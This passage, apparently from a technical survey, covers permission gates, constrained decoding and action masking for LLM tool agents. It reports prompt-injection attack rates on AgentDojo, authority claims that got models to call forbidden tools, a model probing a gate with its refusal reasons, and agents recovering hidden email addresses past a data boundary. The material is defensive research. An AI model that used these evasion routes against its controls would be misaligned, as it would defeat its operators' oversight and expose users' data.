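In these main tests, every expansion was approved automatically, so the solver's distinction blocked nothing. The results therefore depend on how good the model's policies were. The initial policy, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed that review. Stronger models also needed the gate less. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

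### Turning a written policy into rules

A policy written from the user's request can restrict little when the request is vague. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month", the request contains no account number, so the policy cannot tie the payment to the right account. A company's existing rules could help, for example by allowing payments only to people the customer has named or paid before.

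Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns such a document into rules for a gate. It has four stages:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, working through the policy five times.
3. Code checks every proposal, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

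Each rule either forbids certain tools while a condition holds or blocks them until it holds. The model picks conditions, such as "the ticket is basic economy", from a fixed list, and a person has already written the test for each one. During a task, the gate updates its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't unlock a tool by claiming that the user approved something.

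The checks before deployment, which Yu and colleagues call static verification, catch rules that could never work. In a retail policy, the clause "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past the first step, so the compiler removed the lookup tools from the rule. It also checks that the tools exist, that a condition reads an argument the tool has, that some tool can satisfy each precondition, and that reading information doesn't require confirmation. Because of such faults, it repaired or rejected 37% of the proposals from an airline policy and 13% of those from the retail policy.

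Passing these checks proves that a rule has none of the listed faults. It doesn't prove that the rule means the same as the sentence it came from, that every sentence has a rule, or that the rules work together. Two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tools needed to satisfy the other. The model still translates the prose into rules, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

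For example, a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler instead produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. The rule was structurally sound, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over records of an agent that had worked without a gate. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replaying successful runs can expose a rule that blocks too much, but it can't reveal a missing rule.

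On simulated customer-service tasks, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that violated company policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The evaluation used a separate, handwritten set of rules to identify violations. Just over half of the retailer's remaining violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. With the gate, the airline agent made about a third as many changes but completed somewhat more tasks, because many of the changes it made without the gate were mistakes.

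Yu and colleagues also ran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The same 26-billion-parameter open-weight model served as the agent and wrote Progent's policies.

| Gate | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from two bill-payment requests that didn't name the account. But NOMOS had an advantage because AgentDojo has no written policy and NOMOS's developers wrote one. They knew the benchmark, and they revised the banking policy after seeing which legitimate tasks it blocked. In eight of the 288 attack trials, the agent sent the attacker's payment to a payee already in the account's history. The policy allows such payments, and NOMOS's count of zero excludes these trials.

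Fixed rules can be too strict for other work. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one broader rule about whom the agent could act on reduced the number of attacks carried out from 15 in 105 trials to none. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of those tasks involve people or pages that the agent discovers by reading.

### Telling the model, hiding the tool and refusing the call

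A developer can apply a permission by writing it in the prompt, leaving the forbidden tool off the menu, or refusing the call. Uppala compared the first two on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a library of 507 tools. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role by naming the forbidden operation openly, implying it, claiming special authority, or following an innocent request with a forbidden one. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

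| Model | No rule | List of allowed tools in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract describes the 48–68% range as the failure rate of models given explicit instructions, but its results report that range for models given no rule at all. A model that was never told about a restriction isn't disobeying it when it chooses the most suitable tool. The middle column is the fair measure of how well telling the model the rule works, and it still shows a serious problem. Claims of authority, such as "I'm the CFO", worked on Haiku in 22% of cases despite the list.

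The software also forced the models to call a tool, so they couldn't decline. In a separate test that let them decline, Haiku called no tool for 99% of requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy, whether the forbidden tools were hidden or only ruled out in the prompt. Its 11.5% may therefore overstate how often it would break the rule in normal use, although the two tests used different requests. Two of the models are small and old, and a current large model would probably follow the list better.

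The zeros in the last column are guaranteed, because the model can't choose a forbidden tool that isn't on the menu. Hiding tools can still lead to bad calls. With the forbidden tools hidden, Llama called a permitted tool for 71% of the requests that no permitted tool could satisfy.

Refusal is the only one of the three methods that doesn't depend on what the model writes, and it can apply to any argument. However, it wastes a turn, and perhaps several if the agent keeps trying. The methods work well together. A rule in the prompt helps the agent plan, a shorter menu offers it fewer forbidden actions, and the gate refuses any it still attempts.

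Developers must also decide how much a refusal should explain. Progent gives the reason so that the agent can adjust, while Millstone and colleagues report only that the action failed, because reasons reveal the policy. Mellafe Zuvic tested this risk by giving the gate's reasons to a model trying to get around it. None of the model's 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds succeeded, which is mildly reassuring for rules as simple as a list of approved accounts.

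### A trusted boundary around the tools

Millstone and colleagues argue that the gate should control a tool's outputs as well as its inputs. Limits written in a prompt rely on the model to enforce them while it reads text that may be designed to change them. A credential is enforced outside the model, but it specifies only what the account can do. Reviewing the agent's answer is too late, because by then the model has seen the data and the tools have acted. That leaves a gate between the agent and the service, where software can inspect each call before it takes effect and each result before it reaches the model.

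At this boundary, software can refuse a call, hold it for approval, or narrow it, for example by adding a project filter to a search. It can then remove records or fields from the result. The data owner's policy sets the maximum an agent may do, and a second policy for each agent can only reduce it. The credential sets a further limit, so a call succeeds only if both policies and the credential allow it, as in the email example. Millstone and colleagues prove that the agent's policy can never allow something that the owner's policy alone would refuse. Their proof assumes that every call passes through the boundary, that the agent can't fake its identity, and that the software correctly translates each tool's calls and results into terms the policy covers.

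They tested the design with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 71 tasks in simulated versions of the workplace systems Jira and ServiceNow.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt, plus the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
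| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The rules in the prompt made the answers more discreet but hardly changed what the agents read or did. The fall in the last row is partly intended, because the boundary was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. The agents completed 90% of the trials on tasks that should have passed through unchanged, but there were only five such tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the boundary would interfere with ordinary work.

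Some information still leaked. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another, an agent searched the hidden email field for fragments such as "yara" and learned part of the address from the number of matches. The boundary removed the field from the results but still let the agent filter on it.

### Checking again when the call runs

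The candidate set can be out of date by the time the agent acts. For example, the runtime may list `send_email` because the user has approved a message to Dana. While the model writes the message, the user may withdraw the approval, or an administrator may close Dana's account. A gate that only checks the stored list will still allow the call. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. They warned against relying on remembered results of earlier checks because authority can change.

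The gate should therefore test each call against the state and permissions at that moment. This matters most for calls that wait for a person's approval, because a draft can change after the approver reads it and before he approves it. Millstone and colleagues require each approval to apply to one exact, unalterable call, with a deadline and protection against running it twice. Their released prototype can hold a call but not resume it, and it doesn't cancel a waiting call when the policy changes, so the experiment didn't test this part of the design.

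In NOMOS, an attempt to make a change uses up the user's confirmation even if the attempt fails, so the agent must ask again before retrying. This prevents the agent from gradually changing the call into one the user never saw.

A permitted call can also return a new resource that no earlier list could have covered, such as a folder the agent has just created. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with this case. Permission to create the folder doesn't settle who may read it or whether the agent may share it, so the gate needs a separate decision before the folder enters the candidate set.

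Even a fresh check leaves a short gap before the service carries out the call. If an administrator revokes the user's access during that gap, only the mail server can still block the message.

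## Constrained decoding as a way to enforce the set

When a gate rejects a call, the agent loses a turn. Constrained decoding avoids this by stopping the model from writing the forbidden call.

### Masking tokens

At each step of generation, an LLM computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(x) = exp(z_x) / Σ exp(z_y)

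where z_x is the logit of token x and the sum runs over all tokens y in the vocabulary. The software then either draws a token at random with these probabilities or takes the most likely one every time, which is greedy decoding.

Constrained decoding changes the logits before the software picks. It sets the logit of every token that can't continue an allowed output to minus infinity, so that the token's probability becomes zero, and the softmax rescales the others to add up to one. If A is the set of tokens allowed after the text so far, the masked distribution is

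q(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y) if x is in A, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum now runs only over the tokens in A. Suppose the model is about to name a tool and gives "forward" 0.5, "read" 0.3 and "send" 0.1, with 0.1 left for everything else. If only "read" and "send" can begin an allowed name, they become 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

To find A at each step, the software can follow a trie of the allowed names, in which names that start with the same tokens share a branch. The trie below holds `read_email`, `read_event` and `send_email`, for a model whose tokenizer splits these names at the underscore.

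| Text so far | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `read`, `send` |
| `read` | `_email`, `_event` |
| `send` | `_email` |
| any complete name | the token that ends the name |

A real vocabulary may contain "re", "read" and "read_" as separate tokens, so the model can spell the same name in several ways. The software can instead build the trie from characters and allow a token if all of its characters follow a path. At the start, "send" is allowed but "sender" isn't, because only an underscore can follow "send" in this trie.

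The agent also has to write ordinary text, so the mask normally applies only inside a tool call. The model writes freely until it produces the marker that opens a call, and then the software starts following the trie.

### ToolDec

The arguments need a mask as well. *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolDec, an early system that covered both names and arguments. It uses a trie of tool names and a state machine for each tool. These machines work like the refund graph, except that each move is a token instead of a tool call. When the model completes a name, ToolDec jumps to the start of that tool's machine.

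ToolDec generates the machines from the tools' documentation. For a flight search, the machine forces the model to write the name of a parameter, such as `adult`, and then a value of the right type. Since `adult` is a whole number, the model can write only digits, or a comma to finish the value. The model can skip optional parameters but not required ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on models from 2023. The table shows results from one part of ToolEval, a benchmark built on thousands of public web services, where the typical task needs more than seven tools.

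| Agent | Tasks with a syntax error | Tasks answered within the step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B with ToolDec | 0% | 26% |
| ToolLLM, trained for these tools | 21% | 30.5% |
| ToolLLM with ToolDec | 0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 67.5% |

With ToolDec, Mistral went from producing no answers to producing nearly as many as a model trained specifically for the job. Apparently it could already pick sensible tools but couldn't write the calls correctly. GPT-4 already made few such errors, so a strong model has much less to gain. ToolDec also let the researchers delete the syntax rules from the tool descriptions, which cut the average description from 827 tokens to 397.

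The right-hand column counts both correct and incorrect answers. On 68 arithmetic problems, ToolDec removed all of LLaMA's syntax errors, which had affected 27.9% of the problems, but accuracy rose only from 6% to 13.2%.

### Large sets of names

General-purpose decoders accept any grammar, including nested data and complicated text patterns, and compile it into a state machine before generation starts. A plain list of names goes through the same process. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) estimates that compilation would take 25 to 50 seconds for a registry of 2,000 APIs with names of about 30 characters. The compiler fills in a transition for each of the 256 possible byte values at every character, which comes to 2,000 × 30 × 256 ≈ 15.4 million transitions.

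That figure is for a naive compiler. Xu and Bouyarmane found that XGrammar, a widely used decoder, took 75 milliseconds to prepare 1,000 names. Preparation time still matters if the candidate set changes at every step, because the software may have to prepare a new list before each call.

Their own decoder builds a character trie and works out in advance which tokens are valid at each point in it. It does this with the Aho-Corasick algorithm, a 1975 method that finds many search terms in a text in a single pass. Here the search terms are the tokens, and the text is the paths through the trie. The work grows with the number of tokens plus the number of characters in the names. Testing every token at every point would multiply the two, which for 1,000 names means testing about 150,000 tokens at several thousand points.

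| Decoder | Preparing 1,000 names | Preparing 10,000 names | Finding the valid tokens at each step, 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trie automaton | 33 ms | 40 ms | 0.65 µs |
| XGrammar | 75 ms | 239 ms | 5.8 µs |
| LLGuidance | 3 ms | 24 ms | 85 µs |

Preparing the search terms takes most of the 33 milliseconds, but they depend only on the model's vocabulary. A server can therefore keep them and prepare each new list in under 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a set that changes at every step. Xu and Bouyarmane also prove that their decoder, which is faster than a compiled state machine, allows exactly the same tokens.

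These differences would not be noticeable with a single agent. Applying a finished mask to the whole vocabulary takes about 31 microseconds with any of the decoders, while the model takes about 10 milliseconds per token. The differences matter on a busy server. With 256 requests at once, the trie automaton handled 219 requests per second and XGrammar handled 7.5. Most of that gap comes from how vLLM, the serving software in the test, connects to each decoder, since at half that load XGrammar's masking added less than 8% to the model's computing time.

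### When masking changes the choice

Suppose an assistant has the tools `send_money`, `send_email` and `read_email`, and the current permissions exclude `send_money`. The model gives "send" a probability of 0.6 and "read" 0.4. After "send", it gives "_money" 0.95 and "_email" 0.05. After "read", it always writes "_email".

| Tool | Model's own probability | With token masking | Conditioned on the allowed set |
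|---|---|---|---|
| `send_money` | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| `send_email` | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03/0.43 ≈ 0.07 |
| `read_email` | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40/0.43 ≈ 0.93 |

The mask blocks nothing at the first token, because "send" could still lead to `send_email`. The model therefore writes "send" 60% of the time, and without the mask it would nearly always continue to `send_money`. The mask then removes "_money", which leaves only "_email". Forbidding `send_money` makes the agent twenty times as likely to use `send_email`, which is also risky. Greedy decoding makes this worse, because the agent then picks `send_email` every time, even though the unmasked model is much more likely to choose `read_email` than `send_email`.

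The last column shows what the model would choose if the software let it write whole names and kept only the allowed ones. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes the same effect in a simpler case, where a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar allows any string that starts with 1, but the only string it allows that starts with 0 is 00000. There are 17 allowed strings, so the correct probability of 00000 is 1/17. Token masking produces it half the time, because the model writes 0 first half the time and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

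To get the correct distribution, the decoder has to look ahead:

q*(x) is proportional to p(x) · c(x)

where c(x) is the probability that the model, writing freely after x, would end up with an allowed output. In the example c("send") = 0.05 and c("read") = 1, which gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, as in the table. Ordinary masking treats every c above zero as if it were 1.

Grammar-aligned decoding refers to methods that aim at this corrected distribution. The simplest way to reach it is rejection sampling, in which the model generates freely and the software discards outputs outside the set. Here that takes 1/0.43 ≈ 2.3 attempts on average, but it would take 100 if the allowed outputs had a total probability of 1%.

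*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a quicker method called ASAp, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024. ASAp starts with every c at 1, as in ordinary masking, and updates the values from its own samples. The first time a sample passes through "send", ASAp calculates that 95% of what follows is forbidden and lowers c("send") to 0.05, after which it picks `send_email` about 7% of the time. A long output has many more branches, so the estimates can stay too high until ASAp has drawn many samples.

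Tool names are easier to handle than whole programs or documents. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) includes finite sets among the cases where software can compute the correction exactly. With a few dozen candidates, the software can score each complete name, as in the robot-arm system, and choose one with probability proportional to its score.

Careful naming can also remove the problem. If no forbidden tool shares its first token with an allowed one, the mask blocks the forbidden tools at the first token and leaves the relative probabilities of the allowed tools unchanged. With the names `money_send`, `email_send` and `email_read`, the mask would block "money", and the model would choose between the two email tools with probabilities of 7% and 93%, assuming the new names didn't themselves shift these probabilities.

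Xu and Bouyarmane's accuracy tests may contain an instance of this distortion. Gemma 3 12B sorted customer requests into 150 categories with 87.6% accuracy when it wrote freely and 83.0% under the mask. Without the mask, it named a valid category 99.6% of the time, so there were almost no invalid answers to fix. Greedy decoding under a mask gives the same result whenever the model would have spelled the category exactly. The losses therefore probably come from answers with slightly different spelling, which counted as close matches in the free-writing test but became other categories under the mask. In most of the other tests, masking helped or made little difference.

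Training can also adapt a model to a grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this without worked examples, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. Across three tasks and three model sizes, it scored an average of 9.8 points higher than greedy decoding under the same grammar. The method suits a fixed format better than a candidate set that changes at every step, since a new grammar might require new training.

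The corrected distribution can still lead to the wrong response. A model that puts 57% on `send_money` is probably treating the task as one that requires a payment, and neither reading nor sending an email will make one. The agent should tell the user that it can't pay. A gate would have refused the call with an error that the model could react to. A mask returns no error, so if the model sends an email instead, its history on the next turn shows that email as if the model had chosen to send it.

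### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Another objection is that models reason worse when they have to write in a strict format. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported large drops in accuracy. This matters for agents because worse reasoning also leads to worse tool choices.

The loss of accuracy could come from the prompt, which asks for the format, or from the decoder, which enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects by giving models the same prompts with and without a constraint in the decoder. They tested six open-weight models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON and three other formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. On this evidence, the distortion from masking accounts for less than a third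 of the loss.

Some individual effects are much larger than the averages. Qwen3-8B solved 84.0% of the maths problems in free text, about 75% when the prompt asked for JSON, and about 68% when the decoder enforced it. Most of the newer closed models did not have this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text on all three tests. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with enforced JSON, but it lost 59 points on maths when the provider enforced XML. Developers should therefore test the model and format they plan to use.

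In these tests, the models had to write the formatted answer without reasoning first. When Lee and colleagues let them reason beforehand, either in a separate pass or in hidden reasoning, the models recovered most of the lost accuracy.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this within a single response. The model reasons in ordinary text, and when it tries to end the response, the software turns on the constraint and makes the model write its answer as JSON. The comparison below uses primary-school maths problems. In the middle column, the model also reasoned step by step, but inside a JSON field.

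| Model | Free text only | Constraint from the start | Constraint after free reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8% | 66.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9% | 85.7% | 93.4% |

The scores in the first and last columns come from the same reasoning, so the difference between them reflects only how well the software could find the answer. Qwen3-1.7B put its answer where the software could read it in only 47% of free-text responses, which explains most of its low score. The difference between the last two columns shows the effect on reasoning, which is clear for two of the models and small for Qwen3-8B.

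Results depend heavily on when the constraint is switched on. Nguyen and colleagues also tried switching it on at the first opening brace, since JSON starts with one. Qwen3.5-9B then fell from 93.4% to 61.9%, presumably because mathematical notation also uses braces, so the constraint cut off the model's reasoning. An agent that writes code would have the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that constraining the output from the start doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a task of joining the last letters of words, Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% when constrained from the start and 74.0% otherwise. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, but it also cites a result in which strict enforcement lowered scores by up to 8.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues also found mistakes in the prompts from the 2024 research, including one that offered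 seven answers but told the model to choose from four.

The disagreement matters little in practice for agents that reason before they act, because the developer can leave the reasoning unconstrained and mask only the tool call. This avoids most of the performance loss that critics have measured. But all of these experiments scored answers to test questions, and none measured whether masking makes an agent choose worse tools.

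### Keeping the menu and masking the names

Masking also lets a developer change the candidate set without changing the prompt. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how Manus, a general-purpose agent, does this. Its developers first tried loading tools on demand and ran into two problems.

The first was cost, because changing the tool list loses the discount for a repeated prompt. A provider can reuse its stored calculations only up to the first token that differs, and tool descriptions usually come near the beginning. At the prices Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet in July 2025, a million stored tokens cost $0.30 and a million new ones cost $3. A 50,000-token prompt therefore costs 1.5 cents per step if it is stored and 15 cents if it is new. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls, and Manus processes around 100 input tokens for every token it generates, so nearly all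 of its cost comes from the prompt.

Calls to removed tools also remained in the session's history. When the history included a tool that the prompt no longer described, the model sometimes wrote malformed calls or invented tools.

Manus therefore keeps every description in the prompt and uses a state machine to decide which names the model can write at each step. Its tools have names with common beginnings, such as `browser_` for web tools and `shell_` for the command line. The software writes the first part of the model's response itself, a technique known as prefilling, and the model continues from there. There are three versions:

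- The software writes only the opening of the response, and the model may answer in words or call a tool.
- The software also writes the marker that opens a tool call, and the model has to call something.
- The software adds the beginning of a name, such as `browser_`, and the model has to choose a tool from that group.

Prefilling a whole group's prefix avoids the distortion in the `send_money` example. The probabilities after `browser_` are the model's own probabilities for names that start that way, so no correction is necessary. But the control is coarse, because once the shell group is open, the mask doesn't restrict which command the agent runs.

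Manus shows the model a large visible set of tools and uses the mask to restrict its choice to a smaller candidate set. The model still reads the descriptions of tools it can't call, so a malicious description from an outside supplier can influence it even while the mask blocks that supplier's tool. Ji presents the method as a way to make the agent cheaper and more reliable, not as a security measure, and gives no measurements of how much it improved the agent's choices.

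### What model providers offer

Developers can apply any mask to an open-weight model they run themselves, but through a commercial API they can normally use only the constraints the provider has built.

The most common form of constrained decoding is a strict schema, such as Anthropic's `strict` option. This option covers every tool in the request, so it enforces the library T rather than the candidate set V_t. A developer could enforce V_t by declaring only its tools at each step, but changing the declarations would prevent reuse of the cached prompt.

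A list of allowed tools addresses this. OpenAI's API accepts such a list alongside the full set of definitions, and Google's Gemini API accepts a list of allowed function names. The developer can narrow the choice at each step without changing the descriptions, much as Manus does. But she can't inspect the provider's decoder, so her own gate should still check the tool's name if a forbidden call would be dangerous.

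Strict schemas can also restrict an argument to a list of values, such as the addresses in a user's contacts, but providers limit the length of these lists. Xu and Bouyarmane consulted documentation in early 2026 and report a maximum of 1,000 values at OpenAI and failures at around 120 with Gemini. They infer a limit of a few hundred at Anthropic, which stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. A company directory with 5,000 addresses would exceed all three limits, so the developer would have to check recipients in a gate instead.

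### Valid calls that are wrong

A mask guarantees that a call has the right form and, where the developer can list the permitted values, that it uses only those values. It can't ensure that the model chooses the correct one. Xu and Bouyarmane used their decoder to assign medical diagnosis codes from the official American list of 74,719. Every output was on the list, but none was correct. With a list of 1,500 product names, accuracy was 4%.

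An incorrect answer may also be harder to notice once it is valid. A hospital's software rejects a diagnosis code that the model invented, but if a mask turns that code into the nearest real one, the software accepts it and the error goes into the patient's record.

A constraint can even introduce an error. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model reasoned in plain text about a pension question and concluded, "The final answer is $52,500". Once the constraint took effect, the model wrote "52" in the answer field, perhaps because it stopped at the comma. The original figure was also wrong (the correct answer was 25,000), but the constrained output didn't match the model's reasoning. If the field had been the amount of a bank transfer, 52 would have satisfied a schema that only required a positive number. To catch the mistake, a gate would have to compare the amount with the invoice.

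## Action masking in reinforcement learning

Developers usually apply constrained decoding to an already trained model. Researchers who train agents to play games apply the same kind of mask to whole moves, often from the first step of training, so the mask also affects what the agent learns.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. The policy is typically a neural network that applies a softmax to one logit per action, as an LLM does for tokens. The training software then estimates the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise the average reward fastest:

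∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ ]

Here Gₜ is the total reward from step t onwards, and E is an average over many games. The update makes an action more likely when high rewards followed it.

### The masked policy and its gradient

A mask is a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if the agent may take action a in state s, and 0 if it may not. The masked policy is

π′(a|s) = m(s, a) · exp(z_a) / Σ_b m(s, b) · exp(z_b)

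where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions b. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions whose logits are all equal. Suppose that the third action is invalid, and that the agent picks the first and receives a reward of 1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
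| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient for the logit, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient for the logit, masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With a reward of 1, the gradient for the logit of action b is 1 − π(b) if the agent chose b and −π(b) otherwise. A masked action has probability zero, so the agent never chooses it and the gradient for its logit is zero.

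Huang and Ontañón prove that this masked gradient is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem still applies. The proof covers the network and mask together, but not how the network behaves without the mask.

The software has to use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to update the policy. Huang and Ontañón tested a naive version that chose actions with the mask but computed the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. This version earned high rewards, but its policy changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map, it took 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for correct masking. Someone who trains a language model with constrained decoding could make the same mistake.

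### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

The experiments used μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned one point whenever a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. Each action specifies the square of the unit to command, the command, and details such as a direction. On a 24 × 24 map this gives about three billion combinations, but the network chooses each part separately, so it needs only 1,188 logits. The agent can usually command only two units, so a randomly chosen square is valid one time in eight on a 4 × 4 map and one time in 288 on a 24 × 24 map.

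The mask restricted the choice of unit and attack target. Other agents trained without a mask, with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The table shows the average reward per game, using the best of the four penalty settings on each map for the agents trained without a mask. The last column shows the results for agents that trained with the mask but played without it.

| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
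|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, most agents penalized for invalid actions learned to avoid them but harvested almost nothing. With a penalty of 1 point, the agents scored zero even on the smallest map, probably because the penalty discouraged them from trying anything. Agents that used the mask found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map.

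On the larger maps, agents whose mask was removed after training still played far better than agents trained with penalties. But on the 16 × 16 map, they selected an invalid unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps, because they had relied heavily on the mask to rule out invalid units.

Masking each part of an action separately can also leave invalid combinations. A worker, a barracks and the harvest command may all be available, but a barracks can't harvest. Bamford and Ovalle (2021), in *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees*, solve this by arranging the choices as a tree, in which the mask for each part depends on the parts already chosen. The mask for each tool argument likewise needs to depend on the arguments already chosen. If an assistant may share the budget only with Dana but the photos with Dana or Lee, separate lists of files and people would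 let it share the budget with Lee.

### Why agents learn badly without a mask

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of training without a mask, which a correct gradient doesn't explain, to actions that are rarely valid. In the paper's example, an agent must walk down a corridor to a staircase and then descend. Every attempt to descend in the corridor fails, so training lowers the probability of "descend" there. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it.

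If the agent first reaches the staircase after T training steps, the probability that it descends there is at most

e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K adds up the suppression from all T steps. With ten actions and K = 5, the agent would descend less than 0.07% of the time. The proof assumes that an invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and that the corridor and the staircase look similar to the network. Rewarding the agent for varying its actions keeps the probability from falling all the way to zero, but makes learning less efficient.

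A mask prevents this suppression, but it also stops the agent from ever trying to descend in the corridor. The network then gets no training signal to distinguish a corridor from a staircase, and the agent fails when the mask is removed. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore train the network to predict which actions are valid while it learns to play under the true mask. In one comparison, agents scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true mask.

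### Masks that exclude valid actions

A mask can also remove actions that are possible but look unwise. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz et al., 2025) tests this on a system that may switch off a company's air conditioning at most three times a day to keep electricity use below a limit. Without a mask, agents never learned to save the three switch-offs for the peak and failed on every test day. With a mask that allowed switching off only when the forecast was high, they succeeded on every day with perfect forecasts and on 61% of days with moderately inaccurate ones.

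The same approach had mixed results for a warehouse that reorders stock. One mask kept the agent's orders close to a standard rule of thumb, and another kept them at least as large as the rule suggested. When running out of stock was expensive and delivery times varied, the masks reduced average costs from 8.31 to 7.93 and 8.11. When running out was cheap, the rule worked poorly, and the masks raised costs from 3.27 to 3.56 and 3.79. The agents could not learn to ignore the rule because the masks kept them from trying anything else.

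### Shielding

Shielding excludes dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. A developer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment, and an algorithm builds the shield from both.

Suppose a robot must never run out of power, and it is five steps from its charger with enough power for five steps. Moving another step away would do no immediate harm, but the robot could no longer get back, so the shield has to block that move. Gu and Zhu's supervisor for tool agents similarly removes states that lead unavoidably to a forbidden one.

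A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it only the safe actions to pick from, which amounts to a mask. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses and, to interfere as little as possible, should replace the action only if it is unsafe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) points out that both need the same information, because a post-posed shield can replace an unsafe action with one that the preemptive shield would have offered.

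The gates for tool agents also act after the agent chooses an action, but they normally refuse a call instead of replacing it. A moving robot has to do something at every moment, and braking is often a sensible substitute for an unsafe action. An unauthorized payment has no obvious substitute, and a replacement could do something nobody asked for. Replacement can also teach the agent to keep proposing an unsafe action, if the software credits that action with the reward from the safe one that replaced it.

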